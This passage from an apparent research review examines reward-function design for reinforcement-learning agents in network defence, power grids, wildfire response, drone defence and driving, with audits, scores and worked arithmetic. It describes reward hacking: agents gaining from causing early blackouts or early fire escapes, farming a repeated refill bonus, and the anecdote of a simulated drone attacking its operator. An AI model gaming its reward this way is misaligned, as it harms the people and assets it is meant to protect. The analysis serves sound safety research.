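The handling of busy agents also affects what an agent learns. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch four times with the check for busy agents and four times without it. The agents trained without the check were ahead after 100 updates in all four pairs and behind from 200 updates onwards. When both groups were tested with the check on after 400 updates, the agents trained without it averaged −707.6 and those trained with it averaged −457.8. The penalty for discarded orders may not be the cause, because the check also changes which steps the agent learns from and which decision gets the credit for each reward.

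### A more accurate defender with a worse score

The penalty can also make a better-aimed defence look much worse. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that overrides KEEP whenever red is on a host that one of the agents protects, and makes that agent restore the host. Otherwise, KEEP decides. The rule reads the simulator's true state, which no real defender could do, so it is a measuring tool rather than a rival design.

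One version of the rule gave orders at every opportunity, even to busy agents, and the other gave orders only to agents that were free.

| Average per episode | KEEP alone | Rule, not waiting | Rule, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores ordered by the rule | None | 401.8 | 74.3 |
| Completed Restores that hit an intruder | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Score | −187 | −520 | −193 |
| Score without the charge | −110 | −78 | −78 |

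The impatient version of the rule scored 333 points less than KEEP and beat it in only one episode out of 100. Both versions carried out the same actions in every episode, and the 327-point difference between them comes from the penalty for orders that the simulator discarded. Without penalties for discarded orders, the rule scored about 31 points more than KEEP.

Someone who saw the score of −520 might reasonably conclude that restoring infected machines is a bad strategy. Rice and colleagues nearly made the same kind of mistake. For the first month of their project, their software sent orders to busy agents, and three early findings shrank or disappeared once it waited until the agents were free. One of these findings was that decoys harm a supervised defence. The gap behind it fell from 244 points to 41, and the defender with decoys did better in 41 of the 100 episodes.

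Even the patient rule does not clearly beat KEEP on the official score. It scores 5.5 points lower (95% interval for the difference −21.3 to +10.1) because it carries out more Restores and loses a point for each. Whether it is the better defence depends on whether the owner thinks a restoration deserves that extra one-point penalty.

The accuracy figures also depend on the definition of a correct Restore. Here, a Restore is correct if red was on the host just before the Restore finished. If any host with an outstanding alert counts as a correct target, KEEP's accuracy rises from 45.6% to 71.6% for the same Restores. Rice and colleagues found a published table that lists KEEP's accuracy as 61% with no definition of correct.

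### How much of a score is luck

KEEP chooses its actions at random, using probabilities that it learned. TTCP's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate each scenario but not the ones that KEEP draws, so the same defender scores differently each time. Rice and colleagues ran the same 100 scenarios four times with different draws. Scores for a single scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points between runs, while the scenarios themselves differed by only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own choices is therefore

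$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

The 95% interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes with very large swings account for much of it. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is small enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert. It would be too large to separate the top two leaderboard entries, which were 4.65 points apart, if their scores vary as much as KEEP's.

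The randomness is also part of KEEP's defence. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell to −552.22. A published score can therefore depend heavily on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one, and most papers do not report this setting.

Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. After repairing some faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with different seeds, for 2,000 updates each, and got scores of −317, −219 and −190. A designer who trained one agent on each of two reward functions could easily see a 100-point difference that the rewards did not cause.

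For the owner of a critical asset, the worst gap is that the records do not show which failures lowered the score. CAGE 4's function that should break the reward down by host fails with an error. The evaluation script saves each agent's actions and observations but not the reward at each step or the hosts that red held. The standard record therefore does not show whether a total of −187 came mostly from the operational zone during its mission or from hundreds of minor failures elsewhere.

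A published score can conflict with the action counts in the same paper. Rice and colleagues point to HC-MARL, a 2026 defender with a reported score of −146.2. The HC-MARL paper also reports more than 227 Restores per episode in separate trials, which alone would subtract over 227 points. Either the reported score leaves out the Restore penalty, or the agent restored far less often in the scored runs.

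### What trained defenders respond to

Foley and colleagues tested whether their CAGE 2 agents were really trying to defend the network or defended it only as a side effect of some unintended objective. They hid one kind of information at a time from a trained agent and measured how much worse it performed. They also calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a decision.

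Knowing which hosts red had accessed mattered most. The agent trained against the subnet-by-subnet attacker normally scored −17.71 over 100 turns. Without information about scans it scored −44.70, and without information about red's access it scored −781.23. That last score is a loss of nearly 8 points per turn, which red cannot cause just by holding machines, so the agent must have let red disrupt the operational server for much of the episode.

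Foley and colleagues take the agents' poor performance without information about the attacker's location as a sign that the agents know they have to remove attackers. The test does show that the agents weren't ignoring the attacker while collecting points some other way, but it doesn't show that their priorities were right. An agent that deliberately abandoned user machines near the end of an episode would also need to know where the attacker was, and would do just as badly without that information.

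Their other results show that the learned defence was narrow. One agent scored −12.95 against the shortest-route attacker it had trained on but −269.64 against the subnet-by-subnet attacker. The finished system compensates for this with a controller that watches the first four turns, identifies which of the two scripted attackers it faces and hands over to the matching specialist, so its good scores are evidence only that it can beat those two scripts. One version of the controller uses a single rule, which is that red must be the subnet-by-subnet attacker if it scans two different hosts in those four turns. The rule was correct in all 1,000 test episodes, but it would assign the wrong specialist to a real intruder who scanned one host and then explored widely.

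Two of these agents also received a signal for whether their last action had succeeded, which was the least important input. Foley and colleagues argue that the signal is still useful, for example when an attempt to remove an intruder fails. But the original simulator always reported that action as successful, so the signal probably could not have revealed such a failure.

The audit of CAGE 4 shows wasted effort more directly. KEEP completes about 103 Removes per episode, and at most 24.1% of them hit a host with an intruder. Red is present on 18.9% of the hosts that KEEP's agents protect at any given time, so choosing targets at random would do almost as well. Each Remove takes three steps, so the five agents spend roughly 9% of their time using Remove on hosts with no intruder. The reward function does not penalise Remove, so KEEP has little incentive to be selective.

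Its Restores are better targeted, but more than half still wipe a clean machine, about 42 times per episode. This is partly because the agent has poor information. Ordinary users set off false alarms, and in a related test, red was present only 28.5% of the time on hosts with an outstanding alert. Restoring a suspicious machine that turns out to be clean may be a sensible precaution, so these Restores are not necessarily evidence of a bad reward.

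Other agents waste orders by issuing them before an earlier action has finished. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards these orders. In 2025, Castro and colleagues built a defender from a language model and grouped 499 of its actions by the explanations it generated. In one group of 101 actions, the model ordered an analysis even though, according to its explanations, it was still setting up a decoy.

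*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) applied similar methods to attacking agents. It tracked them throughout training in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and found problems that rewards alone did not reveal, such as policies that settled too early on one way of behaving.

### Repairing the right fault

The Restore charge involves faults of intention, implementation and interpretation. It is meant to penalise downtime twice, which is questionable. It also applies to discarded Restore orders, which is an implementation error because a machine that blue never wiped has no downtime. Anyone who ranks defenders by total score without counting their Restores misreads the score.

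Changing how TTCP valued different zones would not have properly recovered the 146 points that H-MARL Expert lost without its check, because those values did not cause the loss. Rice and colleagues instead recommend that the simulator openly reject orders to busy agents and deduct points only for orders it accepts. They also want TTCP to list the penalty in its tables and save the reward and true state at every step. Researchers should report how many Restores a defender ordered and how many it completed.

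Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable. Emerson and colleagues therefore released their corrected CAGE 2 as a separate version, which works as long as researchers always state which version they used. CAGE 4's maintainers chose to keep old scores comparable, which left later researchers to deal with the unrepaired faults.

The evaluation script adds up the rewards that a contestant's own code passes on, so a contestant could change the score without changing the defence. This problem had been reported, but Rice and colleagues found the report still unanswered in October 2026. They do not suggest that anyone has exploited the flaw, but it would be hard to justify leaving it unfixed in any future competition.

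## Cases from power grids, wildfires and air defence

Most of the evidence so far comes from network defence, and some of the faults might be specific to a few simulators. Researchers have also trained agents to run power grids and direct firefighting aircraft, again only in simulation, using reward functions that contain several of the same faults. In most cases the formula is the only evidence of a fault, because the researchers did not test whether an agent would exploit it.

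### Early blackouts

Grid operators have to keep every power line below its thermal limit, hold voltages in a safe range and balance generation against demand. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that when a line disconnects, its power shifts to the remaining lines and can overload them in turn. Operators can relieve an overloaded line cheaply by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation, but there are far too many arrangements to check one by one.

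Much of the research on training agents to operate power grids uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. The agent acts every five minutes, and the episode ends early if the grid collapses or any customer's demand goes unmet.

In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) warn that an agent with mostly negative rewards may learn to crash the grid early, because a blackout ends the episode and stops the penalties. The same problem can arise in Yawning Titan if losing a high-value node ends the episode without a large enough penalty.

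Suppose the agent loses *c* points on every step that the grid runs and *P* points for a blackout. With *n* steps left, causing a blackout now gives a higher return than running the grid to the end when

$$P < c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

A full scenario in Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues' experiments lasts 2,016 steps, or one week. If *c* is 1 and there is no discounting, an immediate blackout gives the agent a higher return than finishing the scenario unless the blackout penalty is at least 2,016. This threshold falls to about 100 when γ is 0.99 and to 10 when γ is 0.9.

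A penalty of 50 is therefore enough when γ is 0.9. If the designer raised γ to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead, the agent's best policy would be to black out the region whenever more than 69 steps (just under six hours) remained.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy here because the episodes vary in length. For example, adding 2 points per step turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so the agent does best by keeping the grid running as long as possible.

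Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues chose a positive reward for this reason. They define it through the cost of lost energy, but the electricity price cancels out unless it is zero, which leaves

$$r = \frac{\text{total demand}}{\text{total generation}}$$

The agents' reward was the share of generated power that reaches customers. They trained on a grid with five substations and were tested on 20 one-week scenarios. A policy of doing nothing completed only 3 of the 20 weeks. Every agent trained against an opponent that disconnects lines without warning learned to complete all 20. The experiments did not include a mostly negative reward, so the incentive to cause an early blackout under such a reward follows from the arithmetic and was not observed in these agents.

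### Survival, line margins and energy loss

A reward based on energy loss also determines how heavily a blackout counts relative to those losses. Halving losses from 2% to 1% raises the reward by about 0.01 per step, or 20 points over the week. A blackout loses the agent nearly 1 point for each remaining step. Without discounting, the agent would accept a guaranteed blackout in the last hour and a half of the week in return for halving losses until then.

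In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) prioritise survival with a reward that grows with the logarithm of the time survived, so the agent earns more for later steps than for earlier ones. The agent also gets a bonus for taking no action and a fixed penalty for each line loaded above a threshold.

The test used a 14-substation grid with demand raised by 25% and an opponent that attacked heavily loaded lines at every step. When five lines were already out at the start, the agent scored 99.1 on the survival measure, compared with 0.9 for a grid with no agent. It scored slightly lower, 95.1, when only one line was out. The grid has 20 lines, so there are only 20 such cases, and if the measure runs to 100, a single early blackout would explain the difference.

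The reward in the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues is a weighted sum of three terms. One rewards survival, one rewards spare capacity on the lines, and one penalises energy losses and the cost of changing power stations' output. The cost term is never positive and the line term can fall to −1, so the total for a step can be negative on a badly strained grid. The weights then determine whether the agent has an incentive to let the grid black out early.

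| Main basis of the reward | Used by | Different situations that score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Peter and Korkali | A line just over the threshold and a line far over it |
| Line margins | Marchesini and colleagues | One severe overload among lightly loaded lines, and no overload at all |
| Energy loss | Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues | A safe grid and an overloaded one with equal losses |

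Because the line-margin term is a sum over lines, a grid with an overloaded line can get the same score as a grid with none. In a grid of 20 lines with equal capacity, if 19 are half loaded and one carries 150% of its limit, the margins add up to 19 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 9. If all 20 carry 55%, the margins also add up to 20 × 0.45 = 9, though only the first case would alarm an operator.

### A hospital and a warehouse

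None of these rewards distinguishes a hospital's electricity supply from a warehouse's. Under the energy-loss reward, a megawatt delivered to either counts the same. The other two deal mainly with lines, and give the line that feeds the hospital the same weight as any other.

The simulator ends the episode when any demand goes unmet, so cutting off a warehouse has the same effect on the episode as cutting off a hospital or the whole region. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues therefore gave their agents no action for disconnecting a customer. They note that the simulator ignores the value of lost load, an economic measure of how much a customer loses when the power fails. An agent trained this way may be good at preventing outages, but it does not learn whom to cut off when an outage is unavoidable.

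A designer could let the simulation continue through a partial outage and deduct, say, 50 points per step for the hospital and 1 for the warehouse. This would give the agent a reason to sacrifice the warehouse, but it reintroduces negative rewards. If the hospital were going to lose power for three hours, the deductions would total 1,800 points. The agent would lose fewer points by causing a total blackout with a penalty of 1,000, if that ended the episode. The simulation would therefore have to continue after a blackout as well, with deductions for every customer until the power returned.

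### What a death counts for in a wildfire

The grid designers' remedy, a positive reward for every step, doesn't suit firefighting. An episode can end with the fire either out or out of control, so the reward would give the agent a reason to keep the fire burning.

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, use a score that starts at 1 and falls as the fire does damage. They trained an agent to direct two large air tankers in a simulation of the January 2025 Palisades fire in California. Their score, the measure of effectiveness, is

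$$\text{MoE} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A}{A_{\max}} + \frac{D}{D_{\max}} + \frac{E}{E_{\max}} + \frac{C}{C_{\max}}\right) - b$$

The four terms are burnt area, the cost of the damage, carbon dioxide emissions and casualties, each divided by its maximum possible value in the scenario. The term *b* is 1 if the fire leaves the mapped region and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this score.

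Giving each term a quarter looks even-handed, but the maximums determine the real exchange rates. For casualties, the maximum is the population. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, which lists the maximums for three scenarios. For Palisades they are 9,087 hectares and 300,000 people, so burning one hectare lowers the score as much as

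$$\frac{300{,}000}{9{,}087} \approx 33 \text{ deaths}$$

The table shows how much of each other kind of damage lowers the score as much as one death:

| Scenario | Burnt area | Cost of damage | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 0.03 hectares | €0.64 million | 0.44 tonnes |
| Pyrenees (a small mountain town) | 0.99 hectares | €1.75 million | 236 tonnes |
| Salamis (a Greek island) | 0.69 hectares | €2.33 million | 119 tonnes |

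In Palisades, a death counts for as much as 0.03 hectares of land, which is about 300 square metres, or slightly more than a tennis court. This is about a thirtieth of the land that a death counts for in the Pyrenees, only because more people live in Palisades. A fire chief probably would not choose this weighting deliberately.

The real Palisades fire killed 12 people, according to figures that Çetinkaya and colleagues cite. Those deaths would lower the score by 0.00001, while the 95 square kilometres burnt would remove the entire quarter of the score assigned to burnt area.

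The reward terms are correlated to some extent, since a fire that burns through streets increases area, cost and casualties at once. Their relative weights matter when the aircraft can save either a hillside or a neighbourhood. In the first study, the agent could not directly choose to protect a neighbourhood, because its tactics covered water sources, flammable vegetation, slopes and a containment line, but not built-up areas. The follow-up added a tactic for protecting them.

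No experiment has shown an agent sacrificing lives to save forest under this measure. Çetinkaya and colleagues present their results as scores and containment rates, which would barely reflect such a trade-off. For example, if a policy saved 300 people in Palisades and changed nothing else, its score would rise by 0.00025.

### The penalty for an escaped fire

The escape penalty *b* subtracts as much as the four kinds of damage combined at their maximums, so in practice the measure mostly reflects how many fires escape. In the follow-up, 12.1% of Palisades fires escaped when the aircraft used random tactics, and the average score was 0.860. The escape penalty accounted for 0.121 of the 0.140 points missing from a perfect score.

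A large penalty for escape is sensible, and this one is large enough that letting a containable fire escape is never worthwhile. But when a fire will escape anyway, the measure favours an early escape, because the episode ends when the fire crosses the boundary and damage beyond it isn't counted. If one fire escapes when every kind of damage is at 5% of its maximum, and another escapes hours later when every kind is at 30%, they score −0.05 and −0.30. The early escape scores higher, although the delay would have given people time to leave.

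Discounting has the opposite effect during training. At the γ of 0.99 used in the follow-up, postponing the escape penalty by one ten-minute step is worth up to 0.01 points, as much as preventing 4% of the region from burning. The agent may therefore learn to delay an escape even when an earlier one would give a better final score. Both effects follow from the formula, but the experiments did not test for either.

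### Brittleness in trained firefighting agents

The follow-up does contain a fault that appeared in trained agents. Çetinkaya and colleagues used a fleet of five seaplanes and five smaller electric aircraft, and trained each agent, which they call a coordinator, for 150,000 episodes. One trained only on Palisades, one only on the harder Pyrenees scenario, and one on both at once. They compared these with random tactics and with a fixed rule that sends the seaplanes to protect built-up areas and the electric aircraft to protect water sources. Each average below comes from 1,000 simulated fires, and no coordinator had trained on Salamis:

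| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades contained 98.1% of the fires there. In the Pyrenees it contained 6.2%, about the same as random tactics, and on Salamis it scored below random tactics. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades is so forgiving that an agent has little reason to learn good tactics. Each coordinator also receives a code for the scenario as part of its input, and the unfamiliar codes may also have hurt this coordinator's performance. They can't fully explain the results, since the other two coordinators performed adequately on Salamis with a code that was new to them.

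Even within one scenario, a coordinator could generalise poorly. When every training fire in the Pyrenees started at the same point, the coordinator scored 0.927 on that fire but −0.069 on fires that started elsewhere in the same four square kilometres. Hotter, drier and windier weather also lowered the best Palisades score from 0.973 to 0.380, although the trained coordinators still outperformed the fixed rule and random tactics.

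The reward formula was the same throughout these tests, so rewriting it would not have fixed the brittleness. Training on more varied scenarios helped, but only when the scenarios were mixed. A coordinator trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires scored 0.941 and −0.006 respectively. Both scores were worse than those of the coordinators trained only on fires in that place. The specialists that Foley and colleagues trained for CAGE 2 were similarly brittle.

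### Suppress everything or let everything burn

Even if the four-part measure seems arbitrary, optimising only the one thing that matters most tends to go badly. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) explains why. The study simulates a century of lightning fires in part of Oregon's Deschutes National Forest, using a policy that either suppresses each fire or lets it burn.

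Their reward has five possible components: firefighting expenses, timber revenue, ecological value, air quality and recreation. They report that optimising any one of these alone tends to produce a trivial policy that suppresses every fire or lets every fire burn. For example, a fire that nobody fights incurs no firefighting expenses, so a policy that minimises them lets every fire burn. Such a policy sacrifices the attributes that its reward omits, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes.

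Combining components gave less extreme policies. McGregor and colleagues wrote four combined rewards to represent different interests and searched for a good policy under each, using decision trees with 14 adjustable thresholds. The reward for home owners counted smoke and recreation, and the best policy for it suppressed about 80% of fires. The rewards for timber companies and for politicians both led to policies that let most fires burn, because this increased the timber companies' harvest and brought the forest closer to the ecological target in the politicians' reward. Two groups with different goals could therefore agree on a policy, which they might never have discovered by arguing over the weights.

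None of the five components accounts for houses or lives. This omission may do little harm in a remote forest, but the home owners' reward would be poorly suited to a forest next to a town.

McGregor and colleagues also observed a form of over-optimisation. A full simulation of one century took up to seven hours, so they searched for policies with a much faster approximation and then ran the highest-scoring ones in the full simulator. The approximation had overestimated the return in every case, because choosing the policies with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates are too high. The overestimates were modest, but a designer would need the full simulation to know that.

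### Rewards for fetching water

HIVEX, a set of simulated environmental tasks, includes three firefighting planes and a village to protect. Siedler (2025), in *HIVEX*, describes the main rewards as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A plane steers to the water around the island | +100 |
| The whole fire goes out, with or without the planes' help | +10 |
| Fire comes within 150 units of the village centre | −50 |
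| A plane crosses the outer boundary | −100 |

Planes also earn rewards for putting out burning trees and smaller rewards for wetting trees that have not yet caught fire. A time penalty adds up to about 1 point over a full episode.

With these values, reaching the water once earns as much reward as keeping the fire away from the village twice or putting out ten fires. Siedler elsewhere describes the reward for picking up water as small, so the 100 may be a mistake or refer to something other than an ordinary refill.

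The harm the 100-point bonus could do depends on how often a plane collects it. If each plane gets it once per episode, every competent policy earns it, and the penalty for the village still influences what the planes do next. If a plane gets it on every refill, the plane could repeatedly fill up and drop the water on the nearest beach. A bonus for evicting an intruder creates the same loop in network defence. The village penalty could offset the bonus if it applied on every step, since 100 steps of fire near the village would then cancel 50 refills.

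Siedler's main results for this task are the total reward and the reward for putting out burning trees. Neither shows how often fire reached the village, and a high total could come from refills. The listed reward amounts make it possible that a plane would shuttle back and forth to refill, but these results don't show whether any did. Comparing how often fire came near the village when the planes flew and when they stayed on the ground would show whether the agents protected it.

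### Air defence

In 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton described a simulated drone that attacked its operator to protect its score. He later said that this was a thought experiment and that nobody had run such a simulation.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained an agent for a more ordinary air-defence problem, deciding which targets to shoot first. In the simulation, swarms of attack drones headed for several high-value zones, and the agent chose which drone each defensive weapon should engage, based on the drones' positions and types and the state of the weapons. Over hundreds of simulated attacks, the agent allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule.

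Average damage is a reasonable measure if losses in different zones add up. Suppose a weapon has time to stop either one drone aimed at a command post worth 10 points or three drones aimed at fuel tanks worth 4 points each. An agent that minimises total damage saves the tanks, because 12 is more than 10. If the base can't function without the command post, this is the wrong choice, but the lower average damage would not reveal it. This example is hypothetical and does not describe what Palmas's agent did.

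## Studies of how designers write rewards

Odd exchange rates like those in the wildfire score usually come from trial and error, in which designers write down plausible numbers, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

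### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people from four US research universities design a reward. Eighteen were PhD students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each participant had an hour, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

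A simple reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches the task's score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating the best policy under it and comparing that policy's score with the best possible score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore written rewards whose best policy does the task badly in at least some layouts.

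One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave them rewards of 1 and −1. Being only hungry got 0.3, and being only thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. An agent that goes for food may become thirsty on the way, and then it gets −1 on every step until it returns to the water.

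Most participants (83%) rated states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. This habit could easily cause trouble in network defence. Suppose a designer gives 1 to a clean, connected network, −1 to a compromised one and 0.3 to an isolated one, because isolation is tolerable. If a connected network would be compromised 40% of the time, staying connected earns an average of 0.2 per step, so the agent earns more by isolating the network permanently.

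With 30 participants, the 95% interval for the 53% figure runs from about 36% to 70%. The program placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and only a third of the placements are diagonal, which is the harder layout. Someone who trained four agents therefore had a 20% chance of never seeing it. Booth and colleagues also used each participant's own discount factor in the check, so some of the failures may come from the discount factor and not from the four rewards.

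### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. They then retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice with at least one of the algorithms.

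In one example, agents trained on a discarded reward spent about 28 steps per episode not hungry. Agents trained with the same algorithm on the designer's final reward spent only about one step in every five episodes not hungry. The largest number in the discarded reward was 1 and the largest in the final one was 100, so here too, the scale of the rewards may have harmed training.

The 68% is a rough measure. A discarded reward counted as clearly better if it gained just four steps per episode, and a typical participant, with three discarded rewards and three algorithms, had about nine chances to meet that standard. The retraining did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it does not show that the final rewards worked better with those.

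Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a purely computational experiment. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a function that ranked above another at 0.99 had only about a 53% chance of ranking above it at 0.8. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11.

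They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written. The correlation between PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, was 0.25, and it was at most 0.13 for every other pair. Randomness in training lowers all these figures somewhat. Still, a designer who has tuned a defender's reward with one algorithm has little reason to expect that reward to suit another.

### Checks on rewards for self-driving cars

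Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, looked for faults in published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

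| What the check looks for | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a style of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane | 13 of 19 |
| Wrong order for two trips that people would easily rank | 7 of 9 |
| More risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| A loophole that trained agents exploit | One mild case |
| Something important left out, such as passengers' comfort | 10 of 10 |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
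| Design by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

CAGE 4 would get a warning for double counting because of its extra charge for restoring a machine.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test give the crash a higher return. One of the seven gives a point for every metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. By their estimate, crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores 501, and staying parked scores 0. Completing the trip scores 1,003, so an agent that can drive well still has a strong incentive not to crash. The flaw matters when a crash is likely and the car should stay parked.

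The third check finds how much risk a reward tolerates. One of the rewards is for crossing a road junction. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time runs out. If the car crashes with probability *q*, driving and waiting are equally good when

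$$0.8\,(1-q) - 10.1\,q = -1, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165$$

An agent therefore scores higher by driving than by waiting even if it crashes on nearly one crossing in six.

The strictest of the nine rewards tolerates about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues calculate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. The comparison is a little harsh, because one of the nine rewards was for a racing game and some of the test routes were only 20 to 40 metres long. But the strictest reward still tolerates a crash on about 4% of trips.

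A realistic penalty for crashing might teach an inexperienced agent never to drive at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

The same check works for a critical server, with isolating the server in place of leaving the car parked. Let *S* be the return when the server stays connected and survives, *I* the return when the defender isolates it throughout, and *L* the return when it stays connected and the attacker takes it. The highest risk of loss at which staying connected still pays is

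$$q = \frac{S - I}{S - L}$$

Suppose the defender earns 1 point for each turn that users can reach the server and nothing while it is isolated. Losing the server deducts 100 points and ends the episode. If an episode lasts 100 turns and any loss comes halfway through, *S* is 100, *I* is 0 and *L* is −50. The defender should then keep the server online unless the risk of losing it exceeds 67%. To match the preferences of an owner who would disconnect it at a risk of 1%, the penalty would have to be 9,950 points.

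Han and colleagues' reward, described earlier, does even worse on this check. With its constants set to 1 and no penalties for individual nodes, the defender gets 1 point per turn while the server is connected, about 0 while it is unreachable, and −1 for losing it. If the loss ends the episode, a defender that loses the server halfway through 100 turns scores about 49, while one that isolates it from the start scores about 0. Like the seven driving rewards, this reward gives a higher score to a policy that is certain to end in disaster than to one that does without the service.

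For a server, though, that ranking can be right. A hospital might sensibly accept a considerable risk to its records system before disconnecting it. Knox and colleagues could also compare the rewards with accident statistics for human drivers, but a network designer usually has no such benchmark and has to ask the owner how much risk would justify disconnecting the system.

They also suggest expressing every outcome in money. This is more practical than it sounds, since the US Department of Transportation already valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Converting the Palisades wildfire score into money would have revealed that it treats a death as equal to €0.64 million of damage, less than a tenth of the US figure.

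### Advice from network-defence specialists

The guidelines by Hicks and colleagues are the closest thing to a collective view on reward design in network defence. They come from an online workshop in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. Its three sessions covered the weaknesses of current simulators, modelling and testing, and best practice. In each session, participants wrote their own answers to set questions on a shared whiteboard, then discussed them as a group. The organisers sorted the answers and their notes into themes, and participants could add to the paper afterwards.

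The guidelines recommend that designers justify the reward function by the goal of the defence and document their reasons. They also recommend simple rewards with few built-in rules of thumb, preferably sparse ones tied to goal states the agent can reach. To evaluate an agent, researchers should look beyond its average return and record which hosts the attacker reached, how often and by what kind of attack, and what the defender did and where.

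The audits of CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 support the advice on documentation and evaluation. The preference for sparse rewards needs more caution. The guidelines support it with experiments by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, and Hicks and Bates are also the guidelines' first two authors. Nine of the 15 authors work at the same institute. The workshop therefore does not independently confirm those experiments.

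Booth and colleagues provide a little independent support. Of the 107 rewards they tested across algorithms, the plain task score was the best for both PPO and A2C. However, agents can learn from that score alone in their test task, Hungry Thirsty, and this may not be true in a large network.

A workshop can reveal problems that experienced people keep running into but have never published, though it can't show that following the resulting advice produces a better defender, because nobody there trains agents with and without it to compare them. Hicks and colleagues also don't report how many participants supported each recommendation. Contributions were anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether the preference for sparse rewards was widespread or came mainly from the people who had tested them.

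The survey of 24 practitioners is good evidence that trial and error is common, but it can't show that trial and error causes bad rewards. The observation study can't either, because 28 of its 30 participants tried more than one reward, leaving only two for comparison. The review of driving papers shows that faulty rewards get published, but not how many crashes they caused.

### Getting priorities from the owner

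Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study knew exactly what counted as success. Someone protecting a real server has to learn this from the server's owner, who may know the business well but has probably never seen a reward function. Researchers in several recent studies have tried to make this learning easier.

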